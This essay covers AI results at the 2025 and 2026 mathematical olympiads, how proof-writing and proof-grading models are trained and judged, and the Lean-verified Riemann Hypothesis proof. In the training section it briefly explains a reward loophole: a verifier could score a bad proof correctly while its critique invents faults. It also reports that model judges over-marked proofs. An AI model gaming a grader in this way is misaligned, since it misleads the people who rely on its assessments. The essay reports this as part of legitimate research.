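Graders give little credit for incomplete work. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) summarises the conventions in its grading instructions: 7 points for a complete and rigorous proof, 6 for a sound argument with a small gap, and 1 for substantial progress of a kind listed in the marking guidelines. Restating the problem, or proving a partial result that the guidelines don't mention, generally gets nothing. A total of 35 therefore usually means five solved problems.

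At the 2026 IMO, a gold medal required 29 points, a silver 23 and a bronze 16, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026). The British team finished equal eighth of 117, and its scores roughly indicate how hard each problem was. All six students got full marks on problems 1 and 4. Alex Chui got full marks on every problem, but the other five students scored a total of one point on problem 3 and four on problem 6.

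### What a proof has to establish

Problem 1 of 2026 starts with 2026 whole numbers on a blackboard, all greater than 1. A move takes two numbers greater than 1 and replaces one with their greatest common divisor and the other with their least common multiple divided by that divisor. Contestants had to prove that the moves always end with exactly one number M greater than 1, and that M doesn't depend on the choice of moves.

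Suppose the board holds only 12 and 18. Their gcd is 6 and their lcm is 36, so the first move leaves 6 and 36/6 = 6. The gcd and lcm of 6 and 6 are both 6, so the second move leaves 6 and 6/6 = 1. The process ends there, and M is 6.

With two numbers there is never a choice of moves. If the board also holds 10, there is, and two possible sequences are:

- (12, 18, 10) → (6, 6, 10) → (6, 1, 10) → (2, 1, 15) → (1, 1, 30)
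- (12, 18, 10) → (2, 18, 30) → (2, 6, 15) → (2, 3, 15) → (2, 3, 5) → (1, 6, 5) → (1, 1, 30)

Both end at 30. A computer could check a million such boards without finding an exception, but a contestant who reported this would not have proved the result for all boards.

The olympiad coach Evan Chen (2026), in *IMO 2026 Solution Notes*, gives a short proof that the moves must end, using the product of all the numbers on the board. A move replaces m and n with two numbers whose product is their lcm, which is mn divided by their gcd. If the gcd is greater than 1, the product of all the numbers falls. If the gcd is 1, that product stays the same, but one of the two numbers becomes 1, and no later move can change it. The product can fall only finitely many times, and at most 2026 numbers can become 1, so the moves must end. When they do, at most one number greater than 1 remains.

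The statement to prove is "exactly one", so a full proof must also rule out a board of all ones. One more sentence is enough for this, because the lcm of two numbers greater than 1 is also greater than 1, so a move can't turn both into 1. Chen's notes, which are deliberately terse, leave that step to the reader, but a strict grader might want to see it.

The second part uses the prime factorisation of each number, such as 12 = 2² × 3 and 18 = 2 × 3². If a prime has exponents x and y in the two chosen numbers, with x no larger than y, the move changes them to x and y − x. These have the same common divisors as x and y, so the gcd of that prime's exponents across the whole board never changes. At the end, every exponent outside M is zero, so the prime's exponent in M must equal that gcd. For 12 and 18, the exponents of 2 are 2 and 1, and the exponents of 3 are 1 and 2. Both pairs have a gcd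 of 1, so M is 2 × 3 = 6, whichever moves are made.

A program that compares final answers can't mark this proof, because it has none. Even when a problem has a final answer, finding it may be easier than proving it. In problem 3, one player marks up to *n* points on a stick, a second player marks up to *n* more, and they cut the stick at the marks and take turns picking pieces. The first player can guarantee a share of 2ⁿ/(2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1), or two-thirds when *n* is 1. A contestant might guess that formula from small cases, but proving it requires, among other things, a strategy for the second player that works against every set of marks. Chen describes a tempting strategy that doesn't work, and gives a stick in five pieces on which all 32 ways of carrying it out fail.

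### From silver to gold

In 2024, Google DeepMind tried the problems with two specialised systems. AlphaProof wrote formal proofs in Lean, which left little doubt about whether they were valid, and AlphaGeometry 2 combined a language model with a program that deduces geometric facts. Together they solved four problems for 28 points, one short of gold, as scored by the mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers. Luong and Lockhart (2025) acknowledge in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that experts first had to translate the problems into formal language and that the computation took two to three days.

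General language models were much worse at proofs at the time. For their paper *Proof or Bluff?*, Ivo Petrov and colleagues gave several of them the new problems of the USA Mathematical Olympiad, a national contest one level below the IMO, in March 2025 and had expert judges mark the proofs. Every model in the first round of tests averaged less than 5 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came out days later, got about a quarter of the points. Some of these models were already good at the AIME, where only the final number counts, so training that rewards correct answers had evidently not taught them to justify those answers.

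Some of the same researchers run MathArena, which tests models on contests soon after the problems appear. *MathArena* (2025) found that publicly available models scored below 40 per cent on the July 2025 IMO, or fewer than 17 points. Two stronger, unreleased models, an advanced version of Google's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model, each solved five problems completely and failed problem 6, for 35 points. Both wrote their solutions in ordinary language and kept to the students' time limit. That year 67 of 630 students won gold, and five had perfect scores.

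Google's result had the better grading, because the IMO's coordinators marked Gemini's solutions by the same criteria as the students'. OpenAI didn't enter, according to Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Chatbots Claim Gold at International Math Olympiad*. Three former IMO medallists marked its model's proofs, as a participant noted in Jiang's (2025) thread, *openai claiming gold medal results*. OpenAI made the more interesting claim about its method, saying that the model used only general-purpose techniques and had no tools or internet access (*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*). Google had trained its version of Gemini on additional proof data, given it a collection of good solutions, and put general hints about IMO problems in its instructions.

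Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* played down both results, arguing that the five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve. Deep Think had solved a fairly hard problem from the American olympiad by May, and even the public Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one of the IMO problems in the best of four attempts. The argument was fair for 2025, because both models failed the one problem that would have shown a new level of ability. Solving the hardest problems of a later contest would therefore be much stronger evidence of progress than another score of 35.

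### Full marks in 2026

In July 2026, Huawei and the social-media company Xiaohongshu (RedNote) announced that their systems, Celia and dots-note-3.0, had each received full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Only seven of the 666 students received full marks, according to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026). The companies received the problems after the students had finished and had to submit solutions within a time limit. Xiaohongshu said that the rules prohibited human intervention and that it had submitted its solutions to the IMO's organisers for grading. The press coverage of both scores relies on the companies' announcements.

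It is unclear how much the model itself contributed to Xiaohongshu's result. The company released a version for download in August, but its developers say the olympiad system used a separate branch of the model inside internal software, which wrote proofs recursively and used tools to evaluate and improve them. The downloadable model therefore did not earn the 42 points that some coverage gave it, as van Weelie (2026) points out in *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview*.

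Anthropic published its own test of Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, in the model's system card. Opus 5 had no tools and no software to organise its work. It wrote four independent solutions to each problem, and a panel of three models judged all 24 correct. Human experts then graded one solution per problem, chosen in advance, and gave each 7 out of 7. The grading wasn't official, and two of the three models on the panel were Anthropic's. Still, 24 correct solutions in 24 attempts are better evidence of reliability than one perfect score. A model with a 90 per cent chance of success on each attempt would get all 24 right only about 8 per cent of the time.

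Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, gave the problems to four models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot and the start-up Axiom Math, and reported 42 points for each. *Premieră mondială* (2026), a newspaper report in Jurnalul, adds that agents based on Claude did the grading. Das's test is the weakest of these tests because no human check was reported and a Claude model apparently graded another Claude model's answers.

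The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes a stricter outside test of five models on the 2026 problems, which appeared after the training data of all five ended. A proof got 7 points if it was complete and 0 if any essential step was missing. A different leading model checked each proof, and three past IMO medallists reviewed the checks. Claude Fable 5 solved every problem, both in Anthropic's own coding software and in AutoFyn, the software the report presents. AutoFyn raised the score of GLM 5.2, a Chinese model, from 20.7 (bronze) to 32.0 (gold) without any change to the model. But better software didn't help the weaker models solve problem 3, which they failed in all 18 runs.

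| Year | System | Points | Conditions | Graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 | Human translation, two to three days | Two mathematicians |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think | 35 | Ordinary language, contest time | IMO coordinators |
| 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model | 35 | Contest time, no tools | Three former medallists |
| 2026 | Celia (Huawei) | 42 | Time limit set by organisers | IMO organisers, by press accounts |
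| 2026 | dots-note-3.0 (Xiaohongshu) | 42 | Same, with internal software and tools | IMO organisers, by the company's account |
| 2026 | Nemotron (NVIDIA) | 30 | Contest time, no tools, hundreds of attempts | IMO graders, by the company's account |
| 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 42 | Anthropic's own test, no tools | Model panel, with experts checking six proofs |

Epoch AI's objection to the 2025 results doesn't apply to the 2026 results. Nearly everyone on a strong national team and every weaker model in the AutoFyn test failed to solve Problem 3 of 2026, but the best models solved it.

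### Training a model to write proofs

The companies whose models got perfect scores have said little about how they trained them. DeepSeek has published a better description of its training, as has NVIDIA, which adapted DeepSeek's method. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs a way to check answers, but a proof in ordinary language can't be checked against an answer key. DeepSeek therefore first trained a model to grade proofs (*DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao and colleagues, 2025).

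The team collected contest problems from an online forum, had an existing model write proofs, and asked human experts to score a sample of the proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1. They then trained a verifier, a model that reads a proof, writes a critique and gives a score. Its reward was 1 minus the gap between its score and the expert's.

Under this reward, a verifier that correctly gives a bad proof 0 gets full reward even if its critique describes an error that isn't there. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a meta-verifier to check whether the faults listed in a critique are real, and used its output to scale the verifier's reward.

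They then trained the proof writer. Its reward was 0.76 times the verifier's score for the proof plus 0.24 times a score for the writer's assessment of its own proof. If the writer can't solve a problem, it can still get up to 0.24 by accurately describing the faults in a worthless proof. It gets nothing if it claims the proof is perfect and the verifier spots the faults.

As the writer improved, its mistakes became harder to find, so the verifier had to improve too. The team had the verifier judge difficult proofs many times, used the meta-verifier to check the criticisms, and trained on the consensus. By the last rounds, this process had replaced human scoring.

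Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, adapted the method to NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra and entered the 2026 contest. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on 414,890 examples, for which DeepSeek V4 Pro had written the initial proofs:

| What the example teaches | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a proof | 58,543 | 14% |
| Repairing a proof after criticism | 67,971 | 16% |
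| Judging a proof | 236,360 | 57% |
| Judging a judgement | 52,016 | 13% |

About 70 per cent of the examples were therefore about judging. They trained another copy by reinforcement learning on 9,597 problems that Nemotron solved in one to three of four attempts, because it would have learned little from problems that it always or never solved. They dropped the reward for self-assessment.

People wrote the problems, which came from Art of Problem Solving, a forum where students and coaches discuss contest questions. People also wrote most of the mathematics in the base models' pretraining data, and experts supplied the scores used to train DeepSeek's first verifier to recognize valid proofs. But Moshkov and colleagues used models to generate all the proofs and critiques in their fine-tuning set. They also worked with Titu Andreescu, who writes olympiad problems, on 200 new problems for testing,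 not training.

Google used more direct human help in 2025. In addition to the collection of solutions, it had data and evaluations from 50 experts, whom Luong and Lockhart thank by name. Training probably requires less human proof writing now, though NVIDIA could use less only because DeepSeek had already built a model that writes good proofs.

### Hundreds of attempts, one submission

During the contest, NVIDIA's system began each problem with 384 attempts. It gave the original Nemotron and the two specialists eight sets of instructions each, such as proving useful intermediate results first or searching for counterexamples. Each specialist then judged every proof eight times, and a proof passed only if it received full marks all 16 times. If none passed, the system took up to 16 of the best proofs with their critiques and produced up to 192 revisions, repeating this for at most eight rounds.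 At the end, all three models scored the remaining candidates, and the system submitted one proof per problem.

The system used 2.31 billion tokens and nearly 4,800 chip-hours, equivalent to more than 500 chips running for the nine hours of the contest. It used 5.6 million tokens to find and check its proof of problem 1, and 312 million for problem 6. It solved every problem completely except problems 3 and 6, which earned one point each.

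Giving the same model more attempts helped only a little. On 30 test problems, worth 210 points, the reinforcement-learning specialist scored 135 with 128 attempts per problem and 139 with 256. Adding 64 attempts by the other specialist to the first 128 raised the score to 159 and used slightly fewer tokens than the 256 attempts. The two specialists had been trained differently and solved different problems, whereas extra attempts by one of them mostly repeated the same ideas.

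A strong general model may not need such a search, since Opus 5 solved the problems one attempt at a time. A gold-medal score may not be expensive either. *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*, by the software company Cline, reports that DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap open model, scored 30 on the 2026 problems for 12 cents. Claude Fable 5 cost about 140 times as much, or roughly $17. DeepSeek's score comes from a single run and is just above the gold boundary, so another run could easily miss gold, and Cline was testing its own software.

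### When models mark the proofs

A search is only as good as its judge, and judging turned out to be hard. Moshkov and colleagues tested several rules on 300 proofs from their test problems. They counted a proof as correct if a separate jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 gave it 7 points:

| Judges and rule | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Original Nemotron, all 8 judgements favourable | 31.6% | 22.8% |
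| Fine-tuned specialist, all 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| Both specialists, all 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| Both specialists, at least 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |

The contest rule, which accepted a proof only if all 16 judgements were favourable, rejected four of every five correct proofs in this set. That is tolerable because a rejected proof stays in the pool, where the system may still improve or submit it, whereas accepting a wrong proof ends the search. The set contained unusually many difficult cases, so the rates would differ on ordinary proofs.

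Unanimity doesn't catch errors that all the judges miss. Of the 25 proofs that passed the contest rule, the jury gave 23 full marks and one 6 points. The last got 0, although every version of Nemotron had given it full marks all eight times. It relied on an invalid symmetry argument, and an explicit counterexample refuted its result.

Model judges were also too generous at the IMO itself. At the end of the contest, NVIDIA's internal judges put the total at roughly 32 points, and so did the jury of rival models when it marked the proofs afterwards. The official graders gave 30. The whole difference came from problems 3 and 6. The error was small, but it fell entirely on the hardest problems, which separate a gold medal from a perfect score. Agreement among models from different companies is therefore weaker evidence that a hard proof is right than it may seem.

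Some automatic grades are more doubtful than others. NVIDIA's judges and the jury had no solution to compare the proofs with. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) tested judges on 1,000 olympiad proofs that experts had already graded, and found that a model doesn't have to be strong to give a pass-or-fail verdict if it can see a reference solution. Anthropic's panel had support that Das's test lacks. It worked from marking schemes that the company had checked against public solutions, which made its job easier, and the human experts agreed with it on the six proofs they read.

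### What fresh problems and official grading settle

Contamination is the usual objection to high scores on mathematics tests, and it is justified, since some Qwen models could recite old AIME problems from memory. New problems prevent the simplest form of it. Opus 5's training data ended in May 2026, so it can't have memorised an olympiad from July. But this protection is temporary. Chen's solutions were online the day after the second paper, so a model with web access could have looked them up from then on, and any model trained later may have read them. Newer models' results on the 2026 problems will therefore be weaker evidence of mathematical ability.

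New problems also don't always require new ideas. Chen remarks that problem 1 is essentially Euclid's algorithm for finding a greatest common divisor, applied to 2026 numbers. A model trained on thousands of contest solutions will have been exposed to most of the standard techniques, as will a well-prepared student who practises on past papers. A large part of what the contest tests is recognising which of these techniques fits a new problem. A high score therefore shows that a model can recombine what people have written in ways that its training text didn't spell out, but not that it can invent a technique nobody has used.

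The objection that models were trained specifically for the contest was stronger in 2024 and 2025 than it is now. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 could do little except mathematics, and Google gave Gemini olympiad hints. People use Opus 5 and Fable 5 for programming and office work. Their developers almost certainly trained them on contest problems too, but without neglecting other abilities.

Official grading establishes whether the submitted proofs are correct, but not how the company produced them. Luong and Lockhart state that the IMO's review in 2025 didn't cover Google's system, its processes or the underlying model. Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition* reports that the organisers couldn't confirm how much computing power the companies had used, or whether people had been involved. A system that makes hundreds of attempts and submits one is also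 doing something no student could do in the time allowed. If the system picks that attempt itself, it has a real ability that takes a lot of computing power, whereas it would be cheating if a person helped to pick. An outsider couldn't tell from the proof which had happened.

Outsiders can now run the test themselves, which is the best answer to that worry. The AutoFyn result for Fable 5 doesn't depend on Anthropic's word about computing power or human help, because other people ran a public model and former medallists reviewed the marking. Combined with the official scores, it makes a very strong case that the best models of 2026 match the best students at this kind of problem. The contest can't show whether the models are better, because seven students also scored the maximum of 42.

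## Do olympiad results carry over to research mathematics?

Olympiad skill has carried over to proving conjectures that people have already stated, and faster than most mathematicians expected. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude produced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, then the best-known open problem in mathematics. Independent programs have confirmed the proof, although nobody fully understands it yet. There is much less evidence that models can decide which questions are worth asking, or build theories that lead to new questions.

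### What a contest leaves out

An olympiad contestant knows that each problem has a short solution that a school student could find, so they can drop any approach that gets long or needs advanced theory. A researcher working on an open conjecture doesn't know whether it is true, let alone whether existing methods can prove it. Researchers also have to judge whether a question is worth years of work.

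According to 科學人's *AI首次獨立破解30年數學懸案！人類數學家最終堡壘已被攻克？* (2025), Emily Riehl of Johns Hopkins University argued in the magazine's December 2025 issue that gold-level olympiad scores did not threaten her job. She wrote that language models still made basic mistakes and that systems that write formal proofs were far from her own research problems. Days later, the start-up Harmonic announced that its system Aristotle had proved a conjecture of Paul Erdős that had been open for nearly 30 years. But Aristotle had proved only a weaker version of the conjecture, and Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, pointed out that the solution was short, fairly easy and possibly in the training data.

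That was still roughly true in January 2026, when the mathematician Daniel Litt judged that models could solve problems at about contest level. Alberto quotes this assessment in *The Month AI Conquered Math* and says it was obsolete by May.

### Hard problems, with and without known answers

Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, consists of research-level problems with definite answers that a program can check. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model scored about 5 per cent. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent.

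The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch issued a corrected set of 43 problems in June 2026, after finding errors in 42 per cent of the problems across FrontierMath. A model gets no credit for a correct answer if the answer key is wrong, so the 2025 score may have been too low, but probably not by much. If 42 per cent of the original Tier 4 answers were wrong, and the best model of 2025 did as well on those problems as on the rest, its true score would have been 5/0.58, or about 9 per cent.

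Tier 4 shows that models can handle advanced material, but the people who wrote its problems already knew the answers, and a model has to give only the right answer, not a proof. Epoch's FrontierMath Erdős set instead consists of 68 open problems, which no one had solved. GPT-6 Astra had solved nearly all of Tier 4, but it solved only two of the Erdős problems (3 per cent) within a fixed budget and a reported five (7 per cent) across all attempts. These low scores are hard to interpret, since some of the problems may be out of reach of any known method.

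### Open conjectures fall

Low success rates matter less when a developer can try thousands of problems, or concentrate on a few famous ones. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1946 about how often the same distance can occur among *n* points in the plane. For example, nine points in a 3 by 3 grid have 12 pairs at distance 1. The model found an infinite family of arrangements with many more pairs at the same distance than the best arrangement previously known, which mathematicians had believed was close to optimal.

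In July, Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to refute the Jacobian conjecture, after another mathematician had suggested the problem. According to the conjecture, a function built from polynomials can be reversed by another polynomial function if its Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere. A proposed counterexample is easy to check by computing the determinant and finding two inputs that give the same output. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that several independent mathematicians have verified this one.

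OpenAI's claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, is harder to assess. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth flow can develop an infinite speed under these equations. In September, OpenAI said that its AI agents had shown that this can happen in a fluid pushed by a smooth outside force. The rules of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for each problem, allow such a force.

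Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa came up with the idea of using such a force, Scientific American reported. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had also spent almost a year on related problems with help from Claude and OpenAI's Codex, according to Willison. The two teams were in contact before either published, and a bitter dispute followed. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell how independently OpenAI's agents found their route. In November, Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis* still treated the result's correctness as an open question.

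On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster published a stronger claim, that the speed can become infinite without any outside force. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster* notes that their 79-page proof depends on a numerical certificate they had not yet released. Until they release it, nobody else can check the whole argument.

OpenAI had meanwhile published 722 manuscripts on 6 October. A successor to GPT-6 Astra had produced them from simple prompts about some 4,000 open problems. Even if each manuscript settled a different problem, the success rate would be about 18 per cent. OpenAI supplied Lean proofs for many of the manuscripts and warned that the others could contain errors. Peter Woit of Columbia University, in the hostile blog post *Slopocalypse*, reported that mathematicians had already found some of the proofs to be wrong. He also complained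 that the collection was too disorganised to search, and doubted that all the Lean checks could be trusted. Woit gives no error count, so his post doesn't show that most of the results are wrong, but the 722 manuscripts can't all be counted as established theorems.

At least one of them, a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis (a weaker form of the Riemann Hypothesis), was a major result if correct. Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* reports that Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford had never expected to see the quasi-Riemann hypothesis proved in his lifetime. A claimed proof of the full hypothesis followed six weeks later.

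### What Alpöge and Claude proved

If the Riemann Hypothesis is true, a simple standard formula predicts the number of primes below any large number with an error no bigger than roughly that number's square root. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below one trillion, and the formula's prediction is 38,263 too high. Under the hypothesis, the error at that point can't exceed about 1.1 million.

Bernhard Riemann stated the Riemann hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, extended to complex numbers *s*. The function is zero at the negative even integers, and the hypothesis is that every other zero lies on the vertical line of complex numbers with real part ½.

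An earlier attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis with Claude had failed. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of the model, asked to try the hypothesis, had instead improved a related result. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6 per cent of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros lie on the critical line, where the hypothesis places all of them. Claude raised this lower bound to 67.2 per cent. Anthropic didn't expect the technique to lead to a full proof. There are infinitely many zeros, so even a share of 100 per cent would leave room for rare exceptions. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the hypothesis was no closer to being solved than a week before.

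Alpöge says serious work on the proof began on 6 October, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*. The breakthrough came on 15 November. By the next day, he and Claude had extended the argument to the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a wider family of functions. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) says the extension covers Dirichlet L-functions but not all L-functions.

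Most of what outsiders know about the division of labour comes from a four-page note by Alpöge. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* outlines the note. Alpöge chose the approach, starting from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement about equations in modular arithmetic. For example, if only remainders after division by 5 are kept, y² = x³ + x + 1 has eight solutions, three more than the five expected on average. For any prime *p*, the number of solutions to this type of equation differs from *p* by at most 2√*p*, a square-root error like the one Riemann predicted for primes.

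Stepanov's method constructs a polynomial that is zero many times over at every solution. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution counts as ten zeros, there can be at most ten solutions. Taking derivatives confirms that the zeros are repeated, but this doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge wrote that he replaced the derivatives with transformations applied one after another, and that Claude determined how many the argument needed. He said Claude "far outpaced me" near the end. He also warned that he was no expert in Claude's parts of the argument and that his summary of them might make no sense.

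So the human contribution was substantial, since a specialist in number theory chose a promising approach and steered the work towards it. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he used an internal version of Claude, so nobody outside Anthropic could rerun the work at the time. The amount of computation used is also not public. Anthropic had issued no company statement when Alpöge announced the result, so his note is the main evidence of who did what.

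### What the Lean check guarantees

The correctness of the proof doesn't depend on that note. Alpöge released the proof as 17.4 million lines of Lean code, far too much for anyone to read. But Lean's kernel, a small program, checks each step by the same logical rules, regardless of who wrote the code or how persuasive the explanation is. This matters for AI-written mathematics because polished text no longer suggests a competent author. Terence Tao, a Fields Medallist at UCLA, said in Live Science's *Proof by intimidation* that AI proofs "will always look convincing".

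A successful check shows only that the code proves the statement written in it. People still have to confirm that this statement matches the real problem, which is easy to get wrong. For example, Lean defines division by zero as zero, and 3 minus 5 as zero when it works with natural numbers. Someone who forgets such a convention can write a statement that looks like a famous conjecture but is trivially true. *Lean Formalization of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Logan, April 2025) presented a construction that compiled fully in Lean and contained no placeholders for missing steps, but the hypothesis remained open.

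This time the statement was already in Mathlib, the Lean community's library of formal mathematics, where experts had vetted it. The statement is that every zero of the zeta function has real part ½ unless it is a negative even integer or the number 1. The exception for 1 is a technicality. The zeta function is undefined there, but functions in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one.

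In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the day after Alpöge's release, the volunteers certify both the statement and the proof. The main risks and checks were these:

| What might have been wrong | How volunteers checked it |
|---|---|
| The statement differs from the Riemann Hypothesis | It is Mathlib's own definition |
| The code doesn't compile | Dozens of people compiled it without errors |
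| The code proves some other theorem | Two tools compared its theorem with a separate file that imports only Mathlib |
| The proof assumes what it should prove | Andrew Sutherland of MIT found only Lean's three standard axioms |
| The checker has a bug, or the code tampers with it | Several independent checkers accepted an exported copy that can't run any code |

Two of the checkers have been formally proved, relative to set theory, never to accept a false result. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* says that Lean has had bugs, but that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to recur in another written in a different programming language. The proof of the hypothesis could be wrong only if all the checkers missed the same mistake or number theorists misread a short, much-studied definition. Each is very unlikely, so it is reasonable to treat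 the hypothesis as proved.

The Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, because its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Its president, Martin Bridson, called the announcement historic but noted that the rules predate AI. The institute hadn't decided whether Alpöge could receive the prize.

### From 17.4 million lines to 76,000

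On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two much shorter versions. The headline figures mix two ways of counting, since the 17.4 million lines include blanks and comments and the 76,000 don't:

| Version | Lines of code only | All lines |
|---|---|---|
| Original | about 15 million | 17.4 million |
| Readable | about 300,000 | 477,000 |
| Compact | about 76,000 | 113,000 |

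Either way, the compact version is more than 99 per cent shorter. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that outside volunteers had tried to delete code the final theorem didn't use, but this removed only about 8 per cent. Sernau instead turned the proof into one long chain by replacing defined terms with their full definitions, looked for shortcuts across the whole chain, and then divided it up again. Some parts needed entirely new arguments. Claude wrote all the code and the accompanying explanations, while people gave direction and suggestions.

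According to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo reported on 26 November that he had finished checking the compact version with software, which had found no errors. No mathematician had read either of the short versions from beginning to end when Sernau released them.

The shortening shows that the original size was mostly waste, but it is little evidence of how difficult the argument is, and it doesn't give anyone a readable proof. Alpöge had mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, then said the figure was a joke, so estimates scaled down from it are worthless. Rubinstein has used Claude, Codex and Gemini to draft an account of the ideas, which had reached 265 pages by 22 November, with several intermediate results still lacking a readable proof. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London expects that mathematicians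 working together could get a full version below 10,000 pages, and perhaps below 1,000, according to HeadTopics' *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*.

### How much came from human text?

Every result whose origin is public started from human mathematics. The Riemann proof adapts Stepanov's method, and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work uses the approach of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. For the August result on the zeros, Claude drew on decades of earlier research and downloaded 54 papers while it worked. New human ideas also still help. Tao described how, days after a young mathematician, Stadlmann, published a result on gaps between primes, several AI companies announced stronger versions of it (Mint, *Learning on the job is crucial for certain professions*).

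However, none of those texts contained the final proof. Contamination is a much weaker objection here than on old contest problems, because a model can't have memorised the answer to a problem that nobody has solved. It might still have learned from an unpublished draft or a private chat. Woit raises that possibility about OpenAI's manuscripts but doesn't show that it happened.

Search clearly contributed a great deal. In the August work, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*, Claude tried 650 ideas that failed, then coordinated about 60 subagents (copies of the model working on parts of the task). It generated 31 million tokens in all. TechSpot reports that the people involved mostly offered encouragement, such as "keep going". Few mathematicians could try and discard 650 ideas on one problem. But making many attempts helps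 only if the model sometimes has a good idea, and James Maynard, a Fields Medallist at Oxford, thought the successful one was new.

Proof checking makes such long searches usable. Anthropic demonstrated this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s. In 11 days, Claude turned the known mathematics into a Lean proof with 29,500 intermediate theorems. If each had a 99.9 per cent chance of being right and nothing checked them, the whole proof would be right about once in seven trillion attempts. Lean exposes each mistake at once, so the model can repair it before building on it. The Claude agents also shared a platform that, according to DAPLab (2026), arranged the statements in a tree so that many agents could prove different branches in parallel.

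The contribution of reinforcement learning is the hardest to determine. It can greatly improve a model's contest mathematics, as it did for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, and a Lean check would make an ideal reward. But no developer has published a comparison of the same base model on the same open problems with and without such training. That comparison would settle the question, and without it we also cannot test OpenAI's suggestion that better text prediction brought research mathematics within reach.

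The evidence suggests that, roughly, the models learned methods from human text and searched for combinations that people hadn't tried, while formal checking removed the ones that failed. In the Riemann case, a human expert also narrowed the search, and nobody knows whether Claude would have found the same route alone.

### Is it new mathematics?

Few mathematicians now dispute that the Riemann proof is correct, but they disagree about how much it is worth before anyone can explain it. Tao said in March that people prize the hypothesis partly because they expect its proof to need a new kind of mathematics, or a new connection between distant fields. After the announcement, he praised the progress but compared the method to strip-mining. "We've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did," he said in The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*. Maksym Radziwiłł of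 New York University objected that the proof doesn't explain why the hypothesis is true. Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal called the release garbled.

Maynard was more hopeful, though he found it slightly unsatisfying that the proof came from AI. In remarks collected in The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, he said the proof could rank among the greatest results in mathematics once people understand it. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago wrote, "Now the work on RH can begin," and compared Alpöge to someone who has found the right volume in a library of every possible book, without having written it in the traditional sense.

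Tao's complaint describes the situation within days of the release and may not stay true. According to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*, leading mathematicians were already starting to understand the argument. If they find a new connection in it, the proof will have been original, even though a machine found much of it and its human co-author couldn't explain it. They may also find that it combines known tools very cleverly. About 6.6 per cent of the original code contains the final argument. Most of the rest builds the tools for it, many of them established theories that nobody had yet written in Lean. Alpöge thinks most of his argument will turn out to be unnecessary.

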